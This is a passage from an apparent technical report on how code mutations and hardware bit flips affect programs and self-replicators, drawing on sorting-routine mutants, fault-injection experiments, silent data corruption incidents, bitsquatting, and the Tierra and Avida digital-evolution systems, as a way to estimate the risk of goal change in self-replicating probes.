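But being able to run is a low standard. None of these programs copies itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether a replicator could still reproduce after an edit, which is half of what viability means for one. A wrong result is also not the same as a new aim. A program that prints its input unsorted, or with two numbers out of place, has failed at its job. Schulte and colleagues did not classify the wrong outputs, so we don't know how many amounted to some other job done well. A small example gives some idea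 of the answer.

### Thirty changes to one sorting routine

This is a version of bubble sort for a list `a` of n different numbers, in positions 0 to n − 1:

```
i = 1
while i < n:
    j = 0
    while j < n - i:
        if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
            exchange a[j] and a[j + 1]
        j = j + 1
    i = i + 1
```

The inner loop goes through the list and swaps any two neighbours in the wrong order, so the largest number ends up last. The outer loop repeats this, stopping one place earlier each time, until the list is sorted from smallest to largest.

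The routine contains eight operators. Three are comparisons, and each could change into any of the other five (the six are <, ≤, >, ≥, = and ≠). Five are arithmetic signs, and each could change into any of the other three (+, −, × and ÷). That makes 15 changes of each type, or 30 single-operator mutants. Suppose that the list starts out unsorted and that the program crashes if it reads a position outside the list. The outcomes are then:

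| What the mutant does | Number of mutants | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | 4 | `i < n` becomes `i ≤ n`, which adds an empty pass |
| Returns the list untouched | 11 | `i < n` becomes `i > n`, so no pass ever starts |
| Crashes | 8 | `j < n - i` becomes `j ≤ n - i`, which reads past the end |
| Runs forever | 4 | `i + 1` becomes `i × 1`, so i never increases |
| Sorts from largest to smallest | 2 | `a[j] > a[j + 1]` becomes `a[j] < a[j + 1]` |
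| Reverses the original order | 1 | `a[j] > a[j + 1]` becomes `a[j] ≠ a[j + 1]` |

Of the 30 mutants, 18 run to the end, and 14 of those give a wrong result. Eleven of the 14 leave the list unchanged, and only three do something orderly that the original did not.

The two mutants that sort from largest to smallest are clear cases of a changed goal, as far as a sorting routine can have one. They make the same comparisons as the original, take the same number of passes, and produce a correct descending list every time.

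The mutant that reverses the list is harder to classify. Because the numbers are all different, the condition `a[j] ≠ a[j + 1]` is always true, so every walk carries the first remaining number to the far end. The list 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes 2, 4, 1, 3. Reversing a list is a coherent task, and the mutant always does it correctly. But its output no longer depends on which numbers are larger, so it has lost the ability to sort. It probably fails the test that Shah and colleagues proposed, which requires a system to keep the capabilities it would need for its intended goal.

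All three of these mutants come from the same comparison, `a[j] > a[j + 1]`. That symbol is the routine's goal code, because it alone determines which order counts as correct. The other operators determine how the routine moves through the list and which numbers it compares and exchanges. If we separate the two, the results look very different:

| Where the change falls | Mutants | Sorts correctly | Leaves the list untouched | Crashes or runs forever | Does something else |
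|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison that sets the order | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Everywhere else | 25 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

The routine is brittle overall, since 23 of the 30 changes leave it useless, but nearly all of the failures come from changes to competence code. For changes to the goal code, v is 1 and d is 3/5, or 2/5 without the reversal. In the report's estimate, g is 5/30, so g × v × d is 1/10 with the reversal and 1/15 without it.

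These fractions shouldn't be applied to real machines. The routine is tiny, its aim fits in one symbol, and I treated all 30 changes as equally likely, which real copying errors would not be. Changing other parts of the code would also produce kinds of failure missing from the table. For example, if i starts at 2 instead of 1, the routine is impaired rather than redirected, because it sorts everything except the last number, which never moves.

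The edits that Schulte and colleagues made could also reverse the sort order, although they only move whole statements and never change a `>` into a `<`. If an edit copies the exchange step to just after the `if`, the copy runs at every comparison, whether or not the `if` has already made an exchange. Two neighbours in the wrong order then change places twice and end up where they began, while two in the right order change places once. The larger number always ends up first, so the result is a perfect descending sort. But the copy has to land in the right place, and deleting the exchange, which is just as easy, only leaves the list unsorted. Most of the 58% were probably failures like this, with a few real reversals among them.

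The programming language also affects the outcome. The main sorting programs in the study were in C, where a program that reads one place beyond the end of a list often keeps running and uses whatever number is stored there. In C, some of the eight crashes in the table would therefore become wrong answers. In an older experiment, Rinard, Cadar and Nguyen altered the end condition of 326 loops in the email program Pine, changing each < to ≤ and each > to ≥. Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) recounts that the altered program had obvious anomalies, but the researchers could still use it to send and receive mail.

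### A lasting error and a passing one

Disturbing a program once while it runs has a different effect from changing its code. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) tested such disturbances in ten short Java programs. They added 1 to a single whole number at one moment in a run, let the program finish, and checked the output. They repeated this for every possible place and time, using a fixed set of inputs. They chose programs whose output they could check completely, so weak tests cannot explain their results.

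For quicksort, a faster sorting method, this took about 151,000 runs. The list was sorted correctly in 78% of them and wrong in 22%, and fewer than 0.4% crashed. In a second experiment, Danglot and colleagues reversed the outcome of a single true-or-false test. The list was then correct in 47% of runs and wrong in 52%, and only 41 of 31,581 runs crashed.

After a single +1, the correct share averaged 66% across the ten programs, ranging from 29% for a program that computes digital fingerprints of text to 94% for one that finds edges in images. After a reversed true-or-false test, the average was 37%, and three programs almost never recovered. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that the smallest changes in software can have the most drastic consequences holds for some programs and some places in them, but not as a general rule.

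Some of the reasons programs recover from errors are simple. Quicksort divides a list around one chosen number, and any choice works, so an error in the choice affects only the speed. A compression program that sets aside 257 places in its dictionary instead of 256 never uses the extra one. A puzzle solver that overlooks a given digit has an easier puzzle and usually reaches the same solution.

Reversing one comparison momentarily during a quicksort presumably leaves some numbers out of place, but it does not produce descending order, because every other comparison still works towards the original order. A copying error in the code reverses the comparison every time, producing a consistent result. Uncorrected copying errors persist, so the low crash rates are relevant to a mutant probe, but the wrong outputs in these experiments look like impairment rather than new aims.

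### From an altered line to a visible failure

Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, introduced 43,577 mutations into ten open-source Java projects and tracked their effects through more than 1.1 million test runs. They identified four stages by which a mutation causes a test to fail. First, the program must reach the altered code. Second, the alteration must change something in the program's memory or the way the altered method ends (a method is a named block of code that other code can call). They call this infection. Third, the difference must still be there when the test finishes, which they call propagation. Fourth, the test must detect the difference and fail.

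In the project commons-cli, which interprets typed commands, 73.8% of the runs that reached a mutation showed an infection. The infection lasted to the end of the test in 66.2% of all runs, and 58.5% of all runs ended in a failed test. Across the ten projects, infection rates ranged from 64% to 94%, and 85% to 93% of infections lasted to the end of the test.

Du and colleagues also recorded how the altered method ended. In 25% to 53% of the failing runs, depending on the project, it ended abnormally, usually with an uncaught error. The share was 30% in commons-cli and 29% in commons-codec. In the other failing runs, the method finished normally but something else was wrong. This resembles the pattern in bubble sort, where wrong results were more common than crashes. However, the count covers only the first time the altered method ends, so it misses programs that crashed later, and it excludes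 mutations that only change the value a method returns.

Many of the abnormal endings came from checks that developers had written to stop the program when something looked wrong. These checks caused 57% of the abnormal endings in one project and none in another. Whether a faulty program stops or keeps running therefore depends partly on how many such checks it contains, not only on how complicated it is.

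Failure rates varied widely with the kind of mutation. Replacing a comparison with its opposite caused 59% of runs to fail, compared with 26% when the mutation only moved the boundary, for instance from < to ≤. Deleting a call to a method that returns no value often altered the program's memory but led to a failed test in only 14% of runs, because few tests checked for what the method was supposed to do.

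Du and colleagues illustrate the stages with a small subscription program that shows how bad a surviving mutant can be. A customer has 10 units of money in an account, and the monthly fee is 10. The program takes the fee, activates the membership, and then cancels it if the balance has fallen below zero. A mutation changes "below zero" to "zero or below". The customer now pays the full fee, ends up with a balance of zero, and immediately loses the membership. The test checks that the payment went through and that the balance is zero, so the mutant passes.

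This program still runs and takes the right amount from the right account, but it then does something its owner would never have wanted. We could call it a slightly faulty subscription service, or a program that charges people and gives them nothing. The value of d depends on which description we accept, much as it did for the probe with an offspring limit of 3. Such cases are not rare among survivors. On average, 41% of the surviving mutants in the ten projects left some difference that the tests could have detected but did not check. Many of those differences may be trivial, because Du and colleagues counted any difference in memory.

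### Programs that a computer has bred

People wrote all the programs described so far, but in genetic programming a computer breeds them. It starts with thousands of random programs, scores each on a task, and lets the best ones produce the next generation. The programs are usually trees. The leaves at the bottom hold inputs and constants, each junction combines the values from the branches below it, and the root at the top gives the answer. Offspring are produced mainly by crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another.

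Researchers in this field long regarded crossover as mostly harmful, as one would expect from inserting a piece of one program into another. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf studied how introns protect evolving programs from this harm. Introns are stretches of code with no effect on the result. They accumulate as programs evolve, and a cut that lands in one does no damage. Nordin and colleagues found that deliberately adding introns could improve the programs' scores and their performance on new cases.

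The harm is greatest early in a run. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes experiments by Riccardo Poli and William Langdon that tracked how often crossover broke up recurring patterns of code. Disruption was frequent at the start of a run, but became much less frequent later for a restricted form of crossover that cuts both parents at the same point. Larger programs are also better protected. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), 90% of the parents whose offspring performed worse than they did were smaller than average. Introns were only part of the reason. Large trees also contained branches that always produced the same value regardless of input, and many changes inside those branches made no difference.

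Langdon (2022) measured this protection directly in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*. In each of ten runs, Langdon bred a population of 50,000 trees for 1,000 generations to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and then took one tree. Five of the ten trees got all 20 numbers right. The ten trees had between 771 and 131,159 junctions and leaves, and were between 33 and 663 levels deep.

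For each of the 20 cases, Langdon then replaced the value at every position in every tree, one at a time, with a random 32-bit number while the program ran. The program's answer did not change in 99.7% of these 9,743,720 disruptions. Adding 1 to the value instead of replacing it gave almost the same result, so the size of the error hardly mattered.

The effect of an error faded exponentially on its way up the tree. The share of errors still having any effect after d levels was roughly

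e^(−d/k), with k between 3 and 5 depending on the tree.

Each level therefore stopped between 18% and 28% of the errors that reached it. About 0.1% to 2% remained after 20 levels, and in a tree hundreds of levels deep, almost no errors from the bottom reached the top. The smallest tree was the most fragile, with about 7.5% of its positions able to affect at least one answer, compared with about 0.1% in the largest.

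Langdon explains the fading as a loss of information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, and nobody can tell from the 8 alone which numbers were added. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and outputs at most 32. Almost every step in a computation loses information in this way, so two runs that differ at one point can easily become identical a few steps later, after which the error has no further effect.

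In the Fibonacci trees, two kinds of step accounted for most of the absorbed errors. One was multiplication by zero, which gives zero however wrong the other number is. The other was a function that looks up the program's answer to an earlier case and returns a default value if that case does not exist. The default is the same whether the requested case is slightly or far out of range. This is why a random number did no more damage than adding 1.

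The few errors that changed an answer were close to the root, mostly within four to nine levels of it. An error at the root always changed the answer, since no later step could remove its effect.

These results seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues, who found that most infections lasted to the end of a test. Much of the difference probably comes from the programs and from what the experimenters measured. Langdon's trees pass values upwards and discard them, whereas a Java program stores values in memory, where a wrong one can stay until something overwrites it. Du and colleagues also counted any difference in memory that the test could have inspected, while Langdon looked only at the final answer. Tests of individual methods also tend to have few steps between the error and the check. A space probe would run long calculations and keep values in memory for a long time, so neither figure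 can simply be applied to it.

It is also unclear how far the effect of depth extends to programs that people write. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, by Langdon and the computer scientist David Clark, looked at mutations in nested code. Langdon planned to examine more C++ programs and hoped that others would do the same in other languages (Langdon, An and colleagues, 2024, *The 13th International Workshop on Genetic Improvement (GI @ ICSE 2024)*).

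If the effect holds, the danger of an error in goal code depends on where the machine uses that code. Code used early in a long calculation has some protection, because later steps may keep the error from changing the result, but code that determines the final choice has almost none. The comparison in the sorting routine is of this second kind, since the exchange follows immediately. So is the faulty planner described earlier, which picks the lowest-scoring action instead of the highest. A probe's offspring limit would probably be another example, because comparing the number of copies made with the number allowed is the last step before the probe starts building again.

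A probe's surroundings can sometimes hide the effect of an error. If one raised the limit on how many offspring the probe could build, for example, a shortage of ore would hide the change until the probe or one of its descendants reached a richer asteroid.

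## Bit flips in working computers

The edits in those experiments moved, deleted or replaced whole pieces of code. A hardware error can be much smaller. A particle hitting a chip or a fault in a worn circuit can flip a single stored bit. Engineers who build computers for aircraft, cars and hospitals have long needed to know what effects such errors have, so they cause them on purpose.

### Flipping bits on purpose

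The method is called fault injection. The engineer first runs a program undisturbed and records its output and running time. A tool then starts the program again, stops it at a random moment, flips one bit and lets it carry on. After thousands of such runs, the engineer counts how many ended in each of four ways:

- The flip is masked, meaning that the output is the same as before.
- The program crashes.
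- The program hangs, usually because it has entered an endless loop.
- The program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. This is silent data corruption.

*ZOFI* (2019) describes the most widely used version. The tool pauses the program at one instruction, picks one of the registers that the instruction uses, and flips a random bit in it. Registers are the few storage places inside the processor that hold the values it is working on. If the instruction writes to the chosen register, the tool flips the bit after the write, because the new value would otherwise erase the flip.

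*FastFlip* (2024) adds a category for errors that the system detects, and notes that detected errors, crashes and hangs are all recoverable, for instance by restoring a saved state. Silent corruption gives no signal that recovery is needed. In this report's terms, a masked flip is neutral and a crashed or hung program is not viable. Any changed goals would have to be among the silent corruptions, along with many ordinary wrong answers.

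The results depend on which bits the engineers choose to flip. In *Quantifying the Accuracy of High-Level Fault Injection Techniques for Hardware Faults*, Wei, Thomas and colleagues (2014) counted only flips in values that the program later read, and did not flip bits in the instructions. They compared two tools on the same six programs, one working close to the source code and the other on machine code. The tools gave similar rates of silent corruption, but their crash rates differed by as much as 40%, so published crash rates are less reliable.

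Stefanakis, Nagarajan and Cintra ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effects of Data Corruption on Application Behavior* (2015). They used ten programs from a standard set of scientific benchmarks. In each of 7.8 million runs, they flipped one random bit in a piece of data just before the program loaded it from memory.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Correct output | 61.1% |
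| Silent data corruption | 23.5% |
| Crash | 15% |
| Hang | 0.3% |

About 85% of the runs therefore finished. The same share of bubble sort mutants ran without crashing, but the two experiments are too different for the match to mean much. In both experiments, a program that went wrong was more likely to give a wrong answer than to crash. Silent corruption occurred in 5.8% of one program's runs and 37.9% of another's.

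### Instructions, addresses and plain data

The effect of a bit flip depends on whether the byte it changes is part of an instruction, part of an address that tells the program where to find something, or plain data such as a price or a temperature.

Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *CHAOS*, injected faults into different parts of a simulated processor while it ran eight small programs. Faults in the instruction cache, a small fast memory that holds the instructions about to run, were almost always fatal, usually because the altered instruction specified an illegal operation or used memory the program was not allowed to access. An older experiment on the Linux operating system, *Characterization of Linux Kernel Behavior under Errors*, injected over 35,000 errors into the kernel's instructions. Four causes accounted for 95% of the crashes, and two of them involved attempts to use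 a bad address. Nearly 40% of the crashes came within ten processor clock cycles, which leaves a faulty machine little time to do anything.

In a few of the runs by Vinciguerra and colleagues, however, an altered instruction sent the program down a valid but unintended path, and it finished with a wrong result after far more work than usual. In one route-finding program, the processor's activity counts in such runs differed from normal by an average of 2,461%.

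Addresses are less fragile than instructions. Suppose that a program's data fill one aligned block of 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte, and that each address is 64 bits long. A flip in any of the upper 34 bits makes the address point outside the block, normally to memory that doesn't belong to the program, and the operating system stops the program. A flip in one of the lower 30 bits makes it point elsewhere inside the block, so the program reads or overwrites the wrong item and carries on. This fits Stefanakis and colleagues' finding that flips in the top bits of addresses were relatively unlikely to cause silent corruption. It also fits *PRESAGE* (2016), which reports that between 18.5% and 32.2% of runs ended in silent corruption after flips in address calculations, depending on which of ten numerical programs was tested.

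In plain data, the effect of a flip also depends on the bit's position. In one program that Stefanakis and colleagues tested, up to 32 of the lowest bits in each fractional number each had less than a 1% chance of corrupting the output when flipped. In a standard 64-bit fractional number, flipping one of those bits changes the value by less than one part in a million. Flipping a higher bit can double the number, change its sign or make it enormous.

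A bit flip in plain data is the most likely to leave a working machine with a wrong value, because an altered number, like the offspring limit of 130, is nearly always still valid. For the machine to keep working, an altered instruction must still be a real operation that makes sense with the instructions around it, and an altered address must still point somewhere the program is allowed to go.

Vinciguerra and colleagues found that faults in main memory were mostly masked or silent and hardly ever caused crashes. Faults in the data caches mostly did cause crashes, which seems to conflict with the 15% in the larger experiment. The data that Stefanakis and colleagues corrupted included addresses as well as plain numbers, as data caches do, so the presence of addresses doesn't account for this. Part of the explanation may be that some of the simulated runs received many faults. *Hardware Versus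 Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019) reports that as the number of errors in a run rises, crashes become more likely and silent corruption less likely. But crashes were still the most common result for the data caches at the lowest fault setting, so the number of faults can't fully explain the difference. Main memory looks robust partly because most of it is idle, so a random flip there usually hits something that the program never reads again.

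None of these experimenters classified the wrong answers by kind, and neither did Schulte and colleagues with bubble sort. The bit-flip results support a high v for errors in plain numbers, but the experiments did not measure d.

### Faulty chips in data centres

Silent corruption in large data centres mostly comes from defective chips that make mistakes repeatedly, unlike injected flips, which are random and happen once. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's machines have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million produce silent corruption. A typical known bad processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks of continuous testing. Mitra and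 colleagues say that programmers of large systems can no longer assume, as they often do, that a hardware error will stop the program at once.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for silent errors during the training of large language models at ByteDance. In 35 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, they found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 showed up as visible failures. That proportion is not comparable with the 23.5% from fault injection, because their system searches for silent errors and would not count a plain crash.

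All the incidents came from lasting but erratic hardware faults. Lei and colleagues repeated the same multiplication about 920,000 times on one GPU, and the result was occasionally close to zero, large with the wrong sign, or infinite. They also found one actual bit flip in memory. A single bit of a number changed after the program saved it and before the program read it back, and the memory's error correction reported no error.

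A silent error can cause visible problems later. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the same company. In one case, a GPU made a mistake while the program was working out how to divide up some data. The program kept running until a later step stopped because two tables had different shapes. Engineers suspected the line of code that had crashed, but that line was correct. In another case, they restarted a training run ten times from the same saved state. The model's error jumped suddenly in six of the runs, at different points each time.

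Chips can also develop defects with age. Zheng and colleagues found only a quarter of the defects before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after around a year of use. A probe's chips would have to last much longer than that, although they could be switched off for most of a voyage.

A defective chip may make a machine misbehave for the rest of its working life without damaging its blueprint. The machine's offspring will then be sound if their own chips are. But a defective chip can also corrupt the blueprint during copying, and a checksum computed after that would match the corrupted version, so it would not detect the error.

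### The Belgian election

Belgium's national election on 18 May 2003 shows what a silent error looks like from outside. Many places used voting computers. That night, the count for Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, gave one candidate more personal votes than the candidate's whole list had received, which is impossible.

The official account is in the *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003) by the Collège d'experts, the panel that Belgium's parliaments had appointed to check the voting systems. Investigators traced the problem to one polling station and recounted its votes from the magnetic cards in the ballot box. The first count had given the candidate 4,096 extra votes, which is 2¹², the amount a counter gains when its thirteenth bit changes from 0 to 1.

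Nobody saw the bit flip. The panel found no fault when it tested the computer, could not reproduce the error, and found nothing in the program's code that could have caused it, so it concluded that a random flip in memory was very probably to blame. The number is the strongest evidence, because an ordinary programming mistake would be unlikely to produce an exact power of two only once.

This was silent data corruption. The program closed the poll and wrote out its results as usual, and it had no second count to compare them with. Officials noticed only because the flip hit such a high bit. A flip in the sixth bit would have added 32 votes, which might well have looked plausible. The recount corrected the total, so the error did not affect the election.

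The machine's aim did not change. The flip altered a record of votes already cast, and the program went on counting as it was built to do. But a probe could store its offspring limit in the same kind of memory, in the same format. If the limit were a 16-bit number, the same flip would raise it from 2 to 4,098, and the probe's program would use the new number as an instruction rather than a record.

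### The Airbus recall

After analysing a recent event on one aircraft, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November 2025 that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" in its A320 family of jets. Industry sources put the number of jets affected at about 6,000, more than half the fleet, according to The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* reports that Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines to replace certain computers that control the elevators and ailerons (the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft) before the next flight.

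Airbus did not name the flight, but Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* links the recall to a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark on 30 October. The plane went into an uncommanded descent that lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The regulator, quoted by The Flying Engineer, described a limited pitch-down with a brief loss of altitude and said the autopilot stayed engaged throughout.

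On this account, the event was again silent data corruption, at least at first. The aircraft's controls did not shut down, and it moved in a way that neither the pilots nor the autopilot had commanded. The diagnosis is less certain than in Schaerbeek, where the size of the error pointed to a particular bit, because Airbus's announcement described what radiation may do but gave no evidence of a specific flip on that flight.

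The autopilot could correct the dive because the error affected the equipment that carries out commands and left the target flight path intact. If the same kind of error had changed the target altitude instead, the autopilot would have steered the aircraft towards the wrong altitude and counteracted any gust that pushed it back towards the right one. In such a system, the machine can counteract an error in its competence code if its goal is intact, but if the goal itself is corrupted, the rest of the machine works to achieve the corrupted goal.

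### Computers sent to the wrong address

The third case comes closest to a changed aim. When a computer opens a website, it first looks up the site's name to find which machine to contact. Memory stores each letter of the name as one byte. In 2011, security researcher Artem Dinaburg showed that a flip in one of these bytes can send the computer to another address, and that anyone who registers that address will receive the visit. *Bit-squatting* (2011), Black Hat's summary of the talk, attributes the flips to heat, radiation and poor manufacturing, which commonly cause such errors in memory chips.

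The first "n" in cnn.com, for example, is the byte 01101110. Each of its eight possible flips has a definite result:

| Bit flipped (from the right) | Character | Resulting name |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | o | con.com |
| 2nd | l | cln.com |
| 3rd | j | cjn.com |
| 4th | f | cfn.com |
| 5th | ~ | not a valid name |
| 6th | N | cNn.com, the same site, because capitals make no difference |
| 7th | . | c.n.com |
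| 8th | not a standard character | not a valid name |

One flip has no effect, two produce a malformed name and the other five produce a well-formed but different name. The effect of those five depends partly on the world outside the machine. If nobody has registered the new name, the lookup fails and the user sees an error message. Otherwise, the computer contacts that site as efficiently as it would have contacted the right one.

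Dinaburg registered 31 domain names, each differing by a single bit from one of eight legitimate domains, and received 52,317 requests in about seven months. The flips probably happened inside computers rather than in transit between them. According to slides by Cisco (2013), a follow-up by Duane Wessels of the internet company Verisign confirmed that the network's lookup process was not the source, because its checksums work.

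When a bit flip changes a web address, the user gets silent data corruption if the wrong site answers and a detected error if no site does. The computer carries out a complete, valid instruction as reliably as usual, but it is not the instruction the user gave. This fits well with the test that Shah and colleagues proposed for trained systems, because the computer keeps every ability it would need to reach the intended site and uses those abilities to reach another.

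Unlike the error in a mutant probe, a bit flip that changes a letter of a web address in a computer's memory normally lasts only until the computer next writes to that part of memory. After that, the same computer reaches the intended site when it requests it again. The computer also doesn't build other computers that start with the wrong address.

According to slides from Boston University, the online game FarmVille was sending visitors to one of the misspelled domains, which caused huge spikes in traffic. The slides give this as an example of a bit flip inside a web server, which then puts the wrong address into the pages it serves. A single error could therefore redirect many machines that had no fault of their own. But the error did not spread as a mutation does. Visitors' computers followed the wrong address without passing it on, so the redirection depended entirely on the one faulty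 source.

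## Self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida

Since about 1990, biologists have kept populations of short programs that do little except copy themselves, with occasional mistakes. Unlike the computers discussed above, which did not copy themselves, these programs can be used to study what an error does to a line of replicators. An experimenter can measure v, the chance that an altered copy is viable, by checking whether the copy makes working copies of its own, without relying on a set of tests.

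### A machine language that tolerates errors

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, by the ecologist Ray (1991), describes a system called Tierra. Each run starts with one program in a block of computer memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. The program copies itself into free memory, the copy gets its own simulated processor, and both go on copying. When the memory is about 80% full, the system begins removing programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but programs that generate errors move up the removal queue. Programs cannot overwrite one another, but they can read and run their neighbours' code.

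Tierra is designed to make copying errors, flipping one bit for roughly every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For a program of 80 instructions, 3% to 8% of copies therefore contain a new error, compared with about one in a million for the invented probe blueprint. Tierra also flips bits elsewhere in memory, at a lower rate. Programs that leave more copies become more common, without anyone scoring them or giving them a target.

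In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray gives three reasons for using a simulated computer. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing. They would also become obsolete along with the hardware. Finally, Ray thought that ordinary machine code might be too brittle to evolve. Hardly any possible machine-code programs work, so Ray concluded that almost any mutation would produce one that doesn't. If so, these programs might not be able to evolve into viruses.

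Unlike ordinary machine code, Ray's new language had only 32 instructions, none of which contained a number. In most machine languages, an instruction comes with numbers such as an amount or an address, and a mutation can change any of them. Ray calculated that one language with ten commands had about 10¹¹ different instructions, counting each combination of command and numbers separately. A Tierra program has to build the numbers it needs. To make 4, for example, it can start from zero, flip the lowest bit to get 1, and shift the bits left twice. Each instruction is five bits long, and five bits have exactly 32 patterns, so a bit flip always produces another valid instruction. It can't produce the illegal operations that stopped many programs in the fault-injection experiments.

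The other change was to how jump instructions specify their destination. An ordinary jump gives an exact address. In Tierra, a jump is followed by a short pattern of markers, which are instructions called 0 and 1 that do nothing when run. A jump followed by 0 0 0 1 sends the processor to the nearest place with the opposite pattern, 1 1 1 0. If there is none within range, the processor ignores the jump and continues. Ray took this idea from proteins, which bind to each other by matching shapes.

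### From one flipped bit to a parasite

Ray wrote the first program, called the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are markers, and it works in four steps:

1. It finds the label 1 1 1 1 at its beginning and the label 1 1 1 0 at its end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its size.
2. It reserves a block of free memory of that size.
3. It calls its copying routine, labelled 1 1 0 0, which copies the program one instruction at a time.
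4. It releases the copy, which gets its own processor, and returns to the second step.

The copying routine's label is 1 1 0 0. If an error changes the third marker to 1, the label becomes 1 1 1 0, the same as the label for the end of the program. The mutant then finds its "end" halfway through and calculates its size as 45 instructions. Because it no longer has a routine labelled 1 1 0 0, it has to call a neighbour's. Its offspring consists of the first 45 instructions and has no copying routine.

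The 45-instruction program can't copy itself on its own. But if an ancestor lies within a few hundred instructions of it in memory, its call finds the ancestor's copying routine and runs it. Ray called such programs parasites. They harm their hosts only by competing with them for memory and processor time, and they compete well because they have less to copy.

The ancestor has 400 bits, and this mutation needs one particular bit to flip. At Tierra's error rates, that should happen about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. The ancestor runs 813 instructions for each copy after its first, so the average wait is about 4 to 10 million instructions. Ray observed that parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions, which roughly agrees with this estimate, especially since other errors may also produce parasites and so shorten the wait.

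### Hosts and hijackers

The parasites don't take over because, when hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to use one. Their failed calls count as errors, so they are removed sooner. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in the cycles that the Lotka–Volterra equations describe.

Ray's parasites depend on their hosts, much as Forgan's predators starve without prey. Chen and colleagues thought a single error was unlikely to produce a predator that depends on prey unless designers had coupled two of the probe's systems. But a designer can couple two systems without noticing. In Tierra, one error both created the parasite and left it unable to reproduce alone. This was possible because the labels for the copying routine and the end of the program differ in only one place. If every pair of labels had differed in at least two places, no single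 flip could have turned one into another.

Later mutations changed the relationship several times. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could overcome their resistance. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved next. One of them differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions and could copy itself without help. If a parasite ran its copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and sent it through code that replaced the stored location and size of the program to copy with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and 27-instruction cheats that exploited them.

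Ray ran an automatic archive for several days and collected more than 29,000 different self-replicating programs. But some populations died out. In two long runs, the programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. At that length, each copy would contain between 0.3 and 1.4 errors on average, and Ray thought that few programs could still copy themselves accurately. Unlike Kowald's probes, which wore out, these populations died out because of errors in their code.

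### A changed aim or a changed means of copying

Ray's parasite is better described as having a new way of copying itself than a new goal. Like the ancestor, it fills memory with copies of itself, and Ray gave the ancestor no other function that a mutation could redirect. The error was in competence code, in a label the program uses to find its own parts. The parasite also fails Shah and colleagues' test, because it can no longer do the ancestor's job alone.

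Builders of probes might still object if a probe took over its neighbour's factory, even to build a perfect copy, because they would care about how their probes reproduce. The ancestor has no rule against using a neighbour's routine. It normally uses its own only because its own is nearer. Its aim is spread through the whole program, so a descendant that loses its own routine and uses a neighbour's can seem to have acquired a new intention.

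The hijacked parasite is closer to a machine with a changed goal. Two numbers, the location and size of the program to copy, determine what its processor produces. After the hyper-parasite replaces them, the processor copies as competently as before, but it copies a different program. However, this change required a neighbour's code that many earlier mutations had shaped. A random error in either number would more likely make the processor copy a useless stretch of memory.

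The parasite also shows that v can depend on a mutant's surroundings. Testing the 45-instruction program alone would lead us to classify the mutation as lethal, but it reproduces faster than the ancestors when it runs among them.

### Every single mutant in Avida

Avida, a later system, has produced far more measurements than Tierra. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) describes how each program occupies one cell of a grid and copies itself using a language of 26 instructions. A new copy takes over a cell, replacing any program already there. Experimenters can also reward computation, though the programs contain no statement of the rewards. If a program reads two numbers and outputs the correct result of a logic operation, such as AND or OR, it gets more processor time and so copies itself faster. In the paper's experiments, the simplest operations doubled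 a program's processor time and the hardest multiplied it by 32.

Because the programs are so short, researchers can make every possible single mutant and run each one. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, did this for 200 programs, half from populations of 100 and half from populations of 10,000, all evolved for 100,000 generations. Each program had 1,250 single mutants. The table gives the median share of mutants for each effect, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

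| Effect of the mutation | Programs from small populations | Programs from large populations |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |
| Reduces fitness by 5% or more | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Reduces fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Neutral | 40% | 26% |
| Increases fitness | 2.6% | 0.08% |

Fitness here means the rate at which a program produces offspring. About two-thirds of the mutants still reproduced, so for these programs v is roughly 0.65, higher than von Neumann expected.

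Biologists call the mutations in the last row beneficial because they increase fitness, but the benefit is to the replicator. An error that made a probe ignore its offspring limit would belong in that row, even though the probe's builders would call it a disaster.

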